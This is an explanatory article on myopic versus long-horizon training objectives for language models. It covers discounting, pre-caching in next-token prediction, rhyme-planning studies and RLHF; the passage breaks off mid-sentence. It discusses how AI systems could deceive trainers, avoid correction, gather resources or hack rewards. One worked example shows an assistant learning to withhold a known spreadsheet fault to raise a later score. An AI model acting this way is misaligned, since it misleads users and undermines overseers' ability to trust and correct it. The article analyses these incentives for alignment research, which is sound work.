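# Myopic training objectives for language models and outcome-directed behaviour

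## What does it mean for a training objective to be myopic?

Developers train a language model by having it produce text, scoring the result, and adjusting the model's internal weights to improve the score. That score is the training objective. An objective is myopic, or short-sighted, when the credit for each action depends only on the reward for that action and not on anything that happens afterwards. For example, developers use a myopic objective when they give a chat model separate questions and grade each answer on its own. The objective would no longer be myopic if the model worked through a long task and developers credited its early actions with rewards that arrived later.

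The difference matters to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because an agent that values later states of the world has reasons to do things nobody asked for. Money and computing power help with almost any later goal, so it has a reason to gather them. Correction by its developers might keep it from its goal, so it has a reason to avoid correction. If it expects training to change it whenever it misbehaves, it also has a reason to behave well only until training ends. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted agents, describes this kind of deception as giving up reward now for reward later, which a short-sighted agent should have no motive to do, though most of the essay covers ways this argument can fail. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith expects that training models towards long-term goals makes motives for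 such scheming more likely.

### One question, two possible replies

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to fix a dripping kitchen tap. The assistant can give instructions for the most common type of tap straight away, or it can first ask which type this one is. Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train a system by rewarding what it does, has standard terms for describing such choices. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, defines most of them. The state is the information the assistant has when it chooses, here the conversation so far. The action is its reply. The policy is the rule that turns a state into probabilities of actions. A language model's weights determine its policy, so training changes the policy by changing the weights. The reward is a single number that follows an action, such as a mark out of ten from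 the user. An episode is a stretch of interaction that ends and then resets, here the whole conversation about the tap.

An episode consists of steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a myopic training method, defines a step as ending when a reward arrives or the environment gives a response that the policy could take into account. By that definition, a whole chat reply is one step, however long it is, because nobody interrupts it halfway.

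Now put invented marks on the two replies. Immediate instructions earn 6, and the follow-up earns 2 when the user comes back to say that the tap looks different. The clarifying question earns only 3, because the user wanted an answer, but the tailored instructions after it earn 9. The 9 is a downstream reward: it arrives at a later step and depends on what the earlier action caused. To compare the two courses one needs the return, the sum of rewards from an action onwards, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every further step of delay:

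$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Answering at once has a return of 6 + 2γ, and asking first has a return of 3 + 9γ. Training therefore favours asking first when γ is above 3/7, or about 0.43, and answering at once when γ is below it. At γ = 1 the returns are 8 and 12, and at γ = 0 they are 6 and 3.

Sutton and Barto's chapter calls an agent "myopic" when its discount factor, γ, is 0. Farquhar and colleagues define myopic optimisation in the same way, or equivalently as an optimisation horizon of one, where the horizon is the number of steps of reward that count towards an action's credit. Full-return reinforcement learning, at the other extreme, credits each action with all the later reward in the episode. It usually relies on a value function, which estimates how much reward the policy can expect from a given state onwards. Myopia is a matter of degree, since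 the horizon can also be two steps or ten.

If each reply affects only its own score, myopically maximising each score also maximises the total, as *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out. Single-query training meets this condition by design, because developers draw every prompt independently of the model's earlier replies and score every reply alone.

In the tap example the longer view looks like plain good sense. But the same arithmetic would favour a first reply that falsely calls the repair dangerous and expensive, if a frightened user then gave top marks to ordinary instructions. The return is only a sum of marks, and the reason why a 3 came before a 9 does not enter into it. This is a case of reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as getting high reward in a way that the designer would not want if the designer understood it. They split it in two:

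- Single-step reward hacking: a policy takes an undesired action and receives a high reward for it. Sycophancy is their example, where a reply agrees with a user's mistaken belief because users mark agreement up.
- Multi-step reward hacking: a policy follows an undesired strategy over several steps and achieves a high return, and at least two of the steps were jointly necessary for that return but individually insufficient.

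Farquhar and colleagues illustrate multi-step reward hacking with a model that first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The model can write correct tests that all have the same right answer, then write a program that always gives that answer. The easy tests get no extra reward on their own, and the program would fail serious tests, but together they get full marks. A myopic objective stops the easy tests from being rewarded for the program's later success. It does not address sycophancy, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

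All of this concerns steps within one episode, but an agent can also be myopic about what happens after the episode ends. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*, a proposal for training a question-answering model with the help of a persuader, has terms for both. An agent with per-step myopia optimises only the reward of its present action, while one with per-episode myopia optimises everything up to the end of the episode and nothing beyond it. An assistant that asks about the tap to get a better second mark lacks per-step myopia, but it has per-episode myopia as long as tomorrow's conversations don't affect its choice.

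Hubinger needs per-step myopia for his persuader, which earns a reward each time its arguments move a forecast of what a person will come to think. A persuader that looked past the present step could release its evidence a little at a time to collect many rewards, whereas one with per-step myopia would reveal everything useful at once. Per-episode myopia matters because, without it, an agent might deceive its trainers in some episodes to secure deployment and so earn reward in others. Hubinger guesses that per-step myopia is also easier to verify, since a checker need only establish whether an agent optimises over several steps at all, not how far ahead it optimises.

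*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the boundary between episodes with a toy problem in which pressing a button gives an agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that maximises only the reward within each episode presses the button every time and, from the second episode on, nets −9 per episode. The essay still treats pressing as the desired behaviour, because an agent that declines the +1 is giving up reward now for a better result in a later episode, which is the same trade a deceptive agent makes.

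The end of an episode is easy to misjudge. Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode", a natural-seeming unit that developers have decided to call an episode, such as a game of chess, from the "incentivized episode", the span of time over which training directly pushes a model to take account of consequences. The two often coincide, but some training set-ups with a nominally myopic objective reward influence beyond the end of the intuitive episode.

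### What the objective favours and what the model pursues

A long horizon rewards a model for steering towards later states, but whether a particular model does so has to be tested separately. Behaviour is outcome-directed when a system chooses its actions because of the later states they bring about, so that it would choose differently if those effects changed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a formal definition of agency on this counterfactual. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt to a wider one.

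In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse slips the wrong way one time in four. It therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time if it goes right and 30% if it goes left. If the odds on the cheese's location were reversed and the mouse could find this out, a mouse whose choice depends on the cheese would go left.

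We can run the same test on the assistant by telling it that the user will read only one reply. If it still asks what sort of tap the user has, the question was a habit. If it gives instructions instead, the question was probably meant to improve the second reply. One such switch is weak evidence, though, because training may have taught the model a rule for that situation.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where one draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will behave as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy,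 while the finished policy, with its weights frozen, does not adapt. Language models fit this distinction less neatly, since a user can describe the changed consequences in the prompt and get a different reply from the same weights.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) defines an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has one on a variable if controlling that variable would help it score better on its objective. A recommendation system rewarded for clicks has a control incentive on its users' opinions, because changing those opinions can lead to more clicks. If its designers instead reward it for the clicks they predict from the users' original opinions, that incentive disappears, but the system still has an incentive to find articles people like. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes such an incentive from an intention. An incentive exists if optimal policies would benefit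 from controlling the variable, whereas an intention depends on why an agent chose its policy. An objective can therefore contain an incentive that no trained model has ever acted on.

A myopic objective could also produce a model that is not myopic. An objective is myopic if later consequences never enter the training signal, whereas a model is myopic if those consequences play no part in its own choices. Training can instil a goal that differs from the one rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. In Carlsmith's example about time, a model rewarded for gold coins collected within ten minutes could still learn the goal of maximising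 gold coins over all time, since pursuing that goal might do quite well within the ten minutes. According to *Open Problems with Myopia*, myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it.

A training objective shapes a model through the learning algorithm, and *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses separate terms to describe incentives at each stage. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

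Suppose a recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Some users are harder to predict than others, so it has an incentive to drive the harder ones away and raise its accuracy. This incentive stays hidden if the training algorithm gets no information about how recommendations change the mix of users. An outer loop, a selection process that evaluates the results of many training updates, does get that information and can reveal the incentive. Even then, the learner may not act on it, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which recommendations put people off, or because improving its predictions raises accuracy more.

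"Present" is a broader notion here than "control incentive". Krueger and colleagues count an incentive to improve later performance as present under myopic reinforcement learning, because acting on it would still improve that performance. The one-step objective has no term for later performance, so it gives the agent no control incentive over it. A model's good behaviour doesn't prove that an incentive is missing, because the model would behave the same way if the incentive were revealed but too hard to act on. Hiding an incentive also doesn't rule out the behaviour it would encourage. A recommender with no incentive to change people's tastes may still change them by accident, since it has no incentive to preserve them either.

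### Three properties under one name

Writers on language models also use "myopic" for at least three properties: not thinking about the future, placing no value on future reward, and being blind to the consequences of one's own output. A model can have any one of these without the others.

A model that predicts the next move in games between strong chess players, and is scored only on that move, will do best if it predicts how the opponent is likely to respond several moves ahead. Such a model does a good deal of computation about future moves, but its objective includes no later reward.

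An objective that leaves out future reward can still depend on consequences. The assistant with γ at 0 is the everyday case, because the user reads the reply before marking it. If the reply flatters or alarms the user, that effect on the world can change the reply's mark. Prediction can also work this way. *AI safety via market making* notes that the truth of a model's predictions can depend on its own output, as when a published warning that a bank will fail starts the run that ruins it. An objective is consequence-blind only if an output's effects on the world cannot change its score, and marks from people who have read the output do not meet that condition, however short the horizon.

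An objective can also be non-myopic even when the model's predictions have no effect on the text it is predicting. Suppose a model is scored on its total accuracy over a document that has already been written. While predicting an easy word, it can use some of its computation to prepare for a hard passage further down, making its current prediction slightly worse to improve a later one. Large language models begin their training on text of this kind.

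## Is next-token prediction myopic?

Next-token prediction is myopic in only one of the three senses. It is consequence-blind, because the model's predictions cannot change the text that developers score them against. But it rewards thinking ahead, as in the chess example, and it counts accuracy over the whole document.

Developers call this stage pretraining. They cut each document into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss at position $i$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Training lowers the sum of these losses over the document:

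$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = -\log p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. Each term in the sum scores a single prediction, but the predictions are connected because the model can do some of the computation for later ones while it makes earlier ones.

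### How a later error trains earlier computation

Nearly all large language models are transformers. At each position in a text, a transformer computes a stack of internal vectors called hidden states, and a mechanism called attention lets it use the hidden states of earlier positions. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) gives the example of a text that begins "The Eiffel Tower". The next word is almost certainly "is", and the tower's location does not help to predict it. Yet models start to retrieve the location as soon as they process the name, and later positions can use it.

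Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show where the training signal for such preparation comes from. Suppose that each position had its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$. A change to that copy could alter the loss at position $i$ and at every later position, but not at earlier ones. In reality all the copies are the same weights, so the gradient, from which the training algorithm works out how to change them, is a double sum:

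$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

These terms form a table, with a row for each position $i$ where a computation happens and a column for each position $j$ where an error occurs. The diagonal terms ($j = i$) train each position's computation on the error in its own prediction, while the off-diagonal terms ($j > i$) train it on errors in later predictions. For example, if the model gets the tower's city wrong, an off-diagonal term changes what it computes at the word "Tower". Such terms can train a model to prepare for a hard word while it predicts an easy one.

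Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why hidden states might be useful for later predictions. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes features that are irrelevant to its present prediction because they will help with later ones. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that help most with the present prediction also happen to help with later ones, so training can produce them without an off-diagonal term.

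To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues trained models with the off-diagonal terms removed. A later position could still read earlier hidden states, but its errors no longer changed how the model computed them. The aim is a set of weights $\tilde\theta$ that is best for present predictions, given whatever hidden states the past has left behind:

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

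The last argument is the copy of the weights used at the current position, and only that copy varies. The *myopia gap* is the difference between the lowest loss a myopic model can reach and the lowest an ordinary model can reach. Wu and colleagues prove that training without the off-diagonal terms finds a myopic solution under certain conditions. One condition is that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum. Neural networks don't meet this condition, so the paper's experiments only estimate the gap.

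The gap could also be small despite a lot of pre-caching, if the ordinary model loses much accuracy on the present token and gains back only slightly more than that on later ones. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate the drop in present accuracy separately. They freeze an ordinary model and train a second one only to predict the present token, using the first one's hidden states for the past. If the second model does much better, pre-caching was making the first considerably less accurate on the present token.

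### How much do language models prepare?

Wu and colleagues began with an artificial task that a small model can hardly do without pre-caching. At each position, the model reads a random number $x_n$ and the result of a coin flip, which is heads with probability $p$. The right answer is $x_n$ on tails and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers on heads. A two-layer model can pre-cache by computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position, where the value has no immediate use, so that a later position only has to add ten stored values. Otherwise, it has to compute ten sines at once in a single layer.

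At $p = 0.3$, the normalised loss was 0.0030 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training. A model that always answers zero gets 1.26, so the myopic model had learned very little. At $p = 0.01$, about 90% of the stored values are never needed, but the ordinary model still learned to store them and reached a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model.

Ordinary language gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on 64-token passages, and measured the average loss per token:

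| Model | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic (reads the ordinary model's hidden states) | 3.26 |
| Bigram baseline (reads only the present token) | 5.33 |

The myopia gap was 0.12, so the myopic model typically gave the right token a probability about 11% lower. But access to earlier text lowered the loss by 2.05 for the ordinary model and 1.93 for the myopic one, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit without learning to prepare for later tokens. The locally myopic model's loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. At this size, breadcrumbs therefore accounted for most of what earlier hidden states contributed, and the ordinary model gave up very little on the current token to help with later ones.

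Wu and colleagues compared myopic and ordinary training on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found that the difference in loss grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. But they started from checkpoints that had already been through ordinary pretraining, so the myopic versions inherited any pre-caching already present. We therefore can't infer from this trend how a large model would perform if its training were myopic from the start. In informal experiments on models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, janus also found that myopic training reduced performance more as size increased, but had no figures to share.

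Factors other than model size also affect the gap between ordinary and myopic training. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories and got a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap about six times that of GPT-2. Some of the difference from GPT-2 may be due to their method. Wu and colleagues still let a later position's errors train the weights that it uses to read earlier hidden states, whereas Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal as well. Their myopic models represented parts of speech about as well as the ordinary ones did, so pre-caching was evidently not needed for simple syntax, but it did help the ordinary models track how far into a story they were.

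Rofin and colleagues describe a third way for a model to end up with features it does not currently need, which they call circuit sharing. Because the model uses the same weights at every position, a feature it learns for one position can also appear at others, where it does nothing. Finding an unneeded feature therefore does not prove that the model is preparing for anything.

They then examined Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, to see whether pre-caching explains why one can partly read future tokens from its hidden states. They compared each feature's effect on the next prediction with its effect on later ones. The features that mainly affected later predictions were less useful for reading up to five tokens ahead, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. However, the comparison describes only the finished model, so it cannot show how each feature arose in training.

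If predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete for the same hidden states, separating them should improve both. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) inserted an extra token after every token of the text. The original token's hidden states remain available to all later positions, while the extra token makes the prediction and soon becomes unavailable. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. A control model with the extra token but no separation had a loss about 0.02 higher than the separated model at every size. The benefit of separation was therefore small and did not grow with model size, and most of the larger model's additional improvement came from the extra computation.

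### Planning a rhyme

Rhyme is a convenient test of planning, because a poet who chooses the last word of a line in advance has to write the rest of the line to lead up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this kind of planning with improvisation, in which a model writes word by word and looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the plan?* that features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the intervention changed the middle of the line as well as the rhyming word. Maar and colleagues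 point out that the study relies on a few persuasive examples from a closed model, and that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce it.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, on rhyming couplets. They measured the average difference between a model's hidden states for lines with one rhyme and for lines with another, then added this difference at a single token near the end of the first line. In one case, this changed Gemma 2 9B's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also deleted the first line and the final word of each couplet and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the second lines had been leading up to it.

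Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used stricter tests and found less planning. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the preceding words to fit. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to anticipate "accountant" to know that the next word is "an". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" on such prompts, and suppressing its features for the planned word made it less likely to do so. In couplets, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. But the second lines written after this change led up to the new rhyme no better than the models' original lines did.

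*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters on rhyming couplets. A simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden states at the line break, and this signal was stronger in larger models. But replacing those states with ones from a different couplet redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, and at most 63% of the time. The other models kept relying on the rhyme word in the first line, which they could look back at when needed. On ordinary text, the classifier was no better than word frequencies at predicting eight tokens ahead.

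These studies agree that models often represent a rhyme before they reach it, and that this ability increases with model size. Researchers still dispute how often the planned rhyme affects the words leading up to it. The open models they tested are all far less capable than the strongest systems of 2026, so frontier models may plan considerably further ahead.

A model can also learn to plan without pre-caching. If a poet has "rabbit" in mind as the rhyme, knowing this helps a model predict the words before it, "like a starving", so the diagonal terms alone could teach the model to work out the rhyme early. Evidence of planning therefore shows that a model computes information about later tokens, but not that it gives up any accuracy on the current token to predict later ones better.

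### Why steering the text earns nothing

When a model writes its own couplet, its early words affect how easily the line can end in a rhyme. During pretraining, its predictions have no such effect, because the poet has already written the line and the model reads the poet's words regardless of what it predicted. The off-diagonal terms pass only through hidden states, and the probabilities the model outputs at one position never enter the loss at another.

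Suppose that half of the documents with a certain opening continue with the word A and the other half with B. The text after A is easy to predict and adds 1 to the loss, while the text after B adds 3. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69 on that word and 2 on the text after it. If the model raises the probability of A to 0.9, its expected loss on the word rises to 1.20, and its loss on the later text stays at 2 because half of the documents still continue with B. If the model's choice of word instead determined the text that followed, the text after A would appear 90% of the time, and the expected loss on the later text would fall to 1.2. The model could then reduce its total loss from 2.69 to 2.40 by steering towards easy text, even though it would be worse at predicting the first word.

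Caspar Oesterheld, in a comment on janus's post, separates this kind of steering from preparation with a toy model. The data consist of triplets $(x, z_1, z_2)$, and the model has three parts:

$$y = f(x), \qquad \hat z_1 = g_1(y), \qquad \hat z_2 = g_2(y, z_1)$$

The first part, $f$, turns the input into an internal representation. $g_1$ predicts $z_1$ from this representation, and $g_2$ predicts $z_2$ from the representation and the true $z_1$. Training adjusts $f$ to reduce both errors, $g_1$ to reduce only the first, and $g_2$ to reduce only the second.

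Since both predictions depend on $f$, it will sometimes trade accuracy on $z_1$ for accuracy on $z_2$. Oesterheld attributes this trade-off to limited capacity, so it would disappear if $f$ were large enough to support both predictions perfectly. The trade-off corresponds to pre-caching in a transformer.

Suppose that $z_2$ is always 0 when $z_1$ is 0 and is otherwise hard to predict. Predicting $z_1 = 0$ too often would not make $z_2$ any easier to predict, because $g_2$ receives the true $z_1$, not $g_1$'s output. For the same reason, hiding a message in $g_1$'s output would not help $g_2$. In Oesterheld's example, $x$ is 10, $z_1$ is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and $z_2$ is the eleventh, 89. If $g_1$ output 55.0000000000034, the decimals would encode the ninth number, 34, which $g_2$ could add to 55 if it received them. Since it doesn't, the decimals only make the first prediction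 slightly worse.

The result would change if $g_2$ read the model's own prediction of $z_1$ and its errors fed back through that prediction. Training would then push $f$ to make $g_1$ output whatever helped $g_2$, although $g_1$ would still learn only from the first error. A transformer uses the same weights for $f$, $g_1$ and $g_2$, so its consequence-blindness depends entirely on reading the true text. That condition holds less well when developers train on text written by models.

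Steering can be difficult to detect from behaviour alone. A contributor to the discussion *steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* proposes looking for a model that avoids saying "A" only when "A" would probably commit it to swearing later, and takes this as evidence that the model is giving up accuracy on the current token. But if the prompt describes an inoffensive assistant, that assistant would probably avoid "A" too, so an accurate predictor should give "A" a low probability even if it places no value on later tokens. Similarly, as janus points out, a consequence-blind model that predicts power-seeking people will predict power-seeking actions.

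### Predicting several tokens or a summary

Next-token training can leave a model with little need to plan. If it fails to foresee "accountant" and wrongly predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the next word becomes easy. Monea and colleagues list several methods that strengthen the signal about the future by adding further losses. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts each of the next $k$ tokens from every position:

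$$L_k = \sum_i \sum_{m=1}^{k} -\log p_\theta^{(m)}(x_{i+m} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

This directly rewards thinking ahead. Information about the third token ahead may have been irrelevant at position $i$ under the old objective, but the model now has to predict that token from there, so a diagonal term can train it to compute that information. The objective is still consequence-blind, because every target is a token that the author has already written. In the example with A and B, the model now also has to forecast what follows the choice, but it does this best by matching how often each continuation occurs, so favouring A still makes its predictions worse.

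The same reasoning applies if developers train a model to predict a summary of the next hundred tokens, as long as a fixed procedure computes the summary from the author's text. If developers train the summariser alongside the model, the loss could fall because the summariser learns to give every text the same summary. That would ruin the training signal, but it would not reward the model for changing the text or influencing a reader.

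*Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a method in which the model makes a series of internal predictions about upcoming tokens before it settles on the next one. Training compares each prediction with the true token at that position. The predictions can draw on one another, so the model can use its forecasts of later tokens to revise its prediction of the next one. If gradients pass between the predictions, training could make an early one less accurate in order to improve a later one, much as in Oesterheld's variant. However, the true tokens don't depend on the model's predictions, so the model still gains nothing by favouring a continuation that would be easier to predict.

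Unlike ordinary next-token prediction, methods that reward a model's written reasoning for improving later predictions let the model's own output affect its later score. In reinforcement learning, too, a model usually has to continue from its own text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may create more pressure to plan, since a model that writes "a" too early must then find a word that fits after it.

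## What changes when training moves from single queries to environments with later rewards?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes the text itself, so its output can affect a user, a file or the next question. Whether training rewards the model for those effects depends on which scores count towards which response. The weight-update formulas for single-query training and full-return RL differ by one term.

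### One prompt, one response, one score

The standard example of single-query training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has been the usual way to turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe two stages. First, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ a score $r(x, y)$. The gap between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$:

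$$p(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{\exp r(x, y_w)}{\exp r(x, y_w) + \exp r(x, y_l)}$$

A response that scores one point higher than the one it is compared with should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%.

In the second stage, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective also contains a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

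$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises that difference. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that, without the penalty, a model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes or produce degenerate, repetitive text.

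Theorists call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler pulls an arm and gets a payout, and the choice has no effect on the next machine. In RLHF, the prompt is the context and the whole response is the arm. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) describes bandits as the special case of reinforcement learning in which actions do not affect the environment. The problem is still a bandit if the prompt includes a long earlier conversation, as long as that conversation comes from a dataset and did not result from the model's own answers.

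The bandit describes how the model is trained, but real use is different. Gilbert and colleagues argue that one cannot meaningfully isolate a chatbot's responses from the longer exchange around them, and that an exchange may influence a user long afterwards. A model trained on single queries has such effects too, although its training reward did not depend on them.

The simplest algorithm for the second stage is called REINFORCE. Leaving out the penalty, its policy gradient, the direction in which it changes the weights, is:

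$$g_{\text{single}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(r(x, y) - b)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change to the weights that would make response $y$ more likely. The number in front sets the size of that change and whether it makes $y$ more or less likely. The baseline $b$ is a typical score for the prompt, often the average score of several other responses to it. Responses that score above the baseline become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely.

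### The extra term

Training becomes a sequential decision process when the user replies, or when the model can run a program and look at the output. At step $t$, the model is in state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, which is a complete response. It gets a reward $r_t$, and the environment produces the next state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Gilbert and colleagues describe the users' replies as the dynamics of a conversation.

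When a model uses tools, the dynamics come from web pages, files and programs, and are less predictable. Zhang (2026) mentions requests that time out and web pages that have changed since the last visit in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how such training assigns credit. The model also sees only part of the state, such as the result of a database query but not the rest of the database. Another survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrasts the "degenerate single-step" decision processes of earlier language-model training with the extended, partly observable ones that agents face.

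The policy gradient now sums over the steps of the episode:

$$g_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Big(r_t + \underbrace{\sum_{k > t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k}_{\text{later rewards}} - b_t\Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Environments with later rewards add the term in the brace, which credits action $a_t$ with every reward that comes after it, whether or not the action affected that reward. Over many episodes, the unrelated rewards average out, leaving the action's effect on later rewards.

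If γ is 0, the term disappears, and training treats every step like a separate query with its own prompt. Unlike in single-query training, the model's first response still helps determine the second state, so it affects which situations the model later trains on. A myopic objective gives the first response no credit for this effect.

### An answer that holds something back

A user asks an assistant to repair a spreadsheet that contains two faults. The assistant can mend both, or it can mend one and keep quiet about the other until the user comes back. The user is a little less satisfied with the partial repair at first, but is delighted when the assistant solves the remaining problem. A user with a working spreadsheet has only a routine follow-up question. With invented scores:

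| First response | Score now | Score next turn | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Withholds the second fault | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The full answer has a return of 0.8 + 0.5γ, and withholding has a return of 0.6 + γ. Myopic optimisation (γ = 0) therefore favours the full answer, with 0.8 against 0.6, while full-return RL with γ = 1 favours withholding, with 1.6 against 1.3. The two returns are equal at γ = 0.4.

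Suppose that training uses a policy gradient, that the model gives each response half the time, and that the baseline is the average credit. Under the myopic objective the average is 0.7, so the full answer gets +0.1 and the withholding answer gets −0.1. Under the full return the average is 1.45, so withholding gets +0.15 and the full answer gets −0.15. The two objectives therefore push the weights in opposite directions on the same conversations with the same scores. The algorithm reinforces whatever preceded the higher total, so under the full return the model can learn to withhold after doing so occasionally by chance, without foreseeing the second turn.

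The penalty for drift limits the size of the effect. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that is best once the penalty counts, which for a single query is:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

If the starting model withholds in 10% of cases and β is 0.1, myopic training would bring the rate down to about 1.5%. Full-return training, which replaces $r$ with the two-turn sum, would instead raise it to 69% if the second-turn scores are held fixed. With β at 1, full-return training would raise the rate only to 13%, but the stronger penalty would hold back useful changes just as much. Farquhar and colleagues object to relying on this kind of penalty for a related reason, because the distance from the starting model has no direct connection to how dangerous a behaviour is.

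Better scoring would also solve the problem here. If the rater noticed the unmentioned fault and gave the partial repair less than 0.3, its total would fall below 1.3 and full-return RL would favour the full answer too. The longer horizon does harm in this example because the rater doesn't know what the assistant left out.

Raters can also consider later effects when they score a single response. They may think about what will happen if the user follows the advice, or reward a clarifying question because the conversation will probably go better after it. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier research that found human feedback often includes such foresight. Some of that research models the feedback as an advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour when later rewards are counted. Single-query training can therefore teach a model to do things that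 pay off later. But the score depends on what the rater expects at the time, and what happens on the next turn can't change it.

### Where does one step end?

So far a whole response has counted as one action, but a language model writes one token at a time, so each token can also be treated as an action. In Rafailov and colleagues' description of this version, the state is the prompt and the tokens so far, and each new token is added to the end. The reward model's score arrives with the last token, and only the penalty for drift applies along the way. Zhao and colleagues add that developers often leave γ at 1, since there are no intermediate scores to weigh against the final one.

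Seen this way, RLHF is not myopic at all, because the first word of a 500-token response gets full credit for a score that arrives at the end. Yet the training is the same. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

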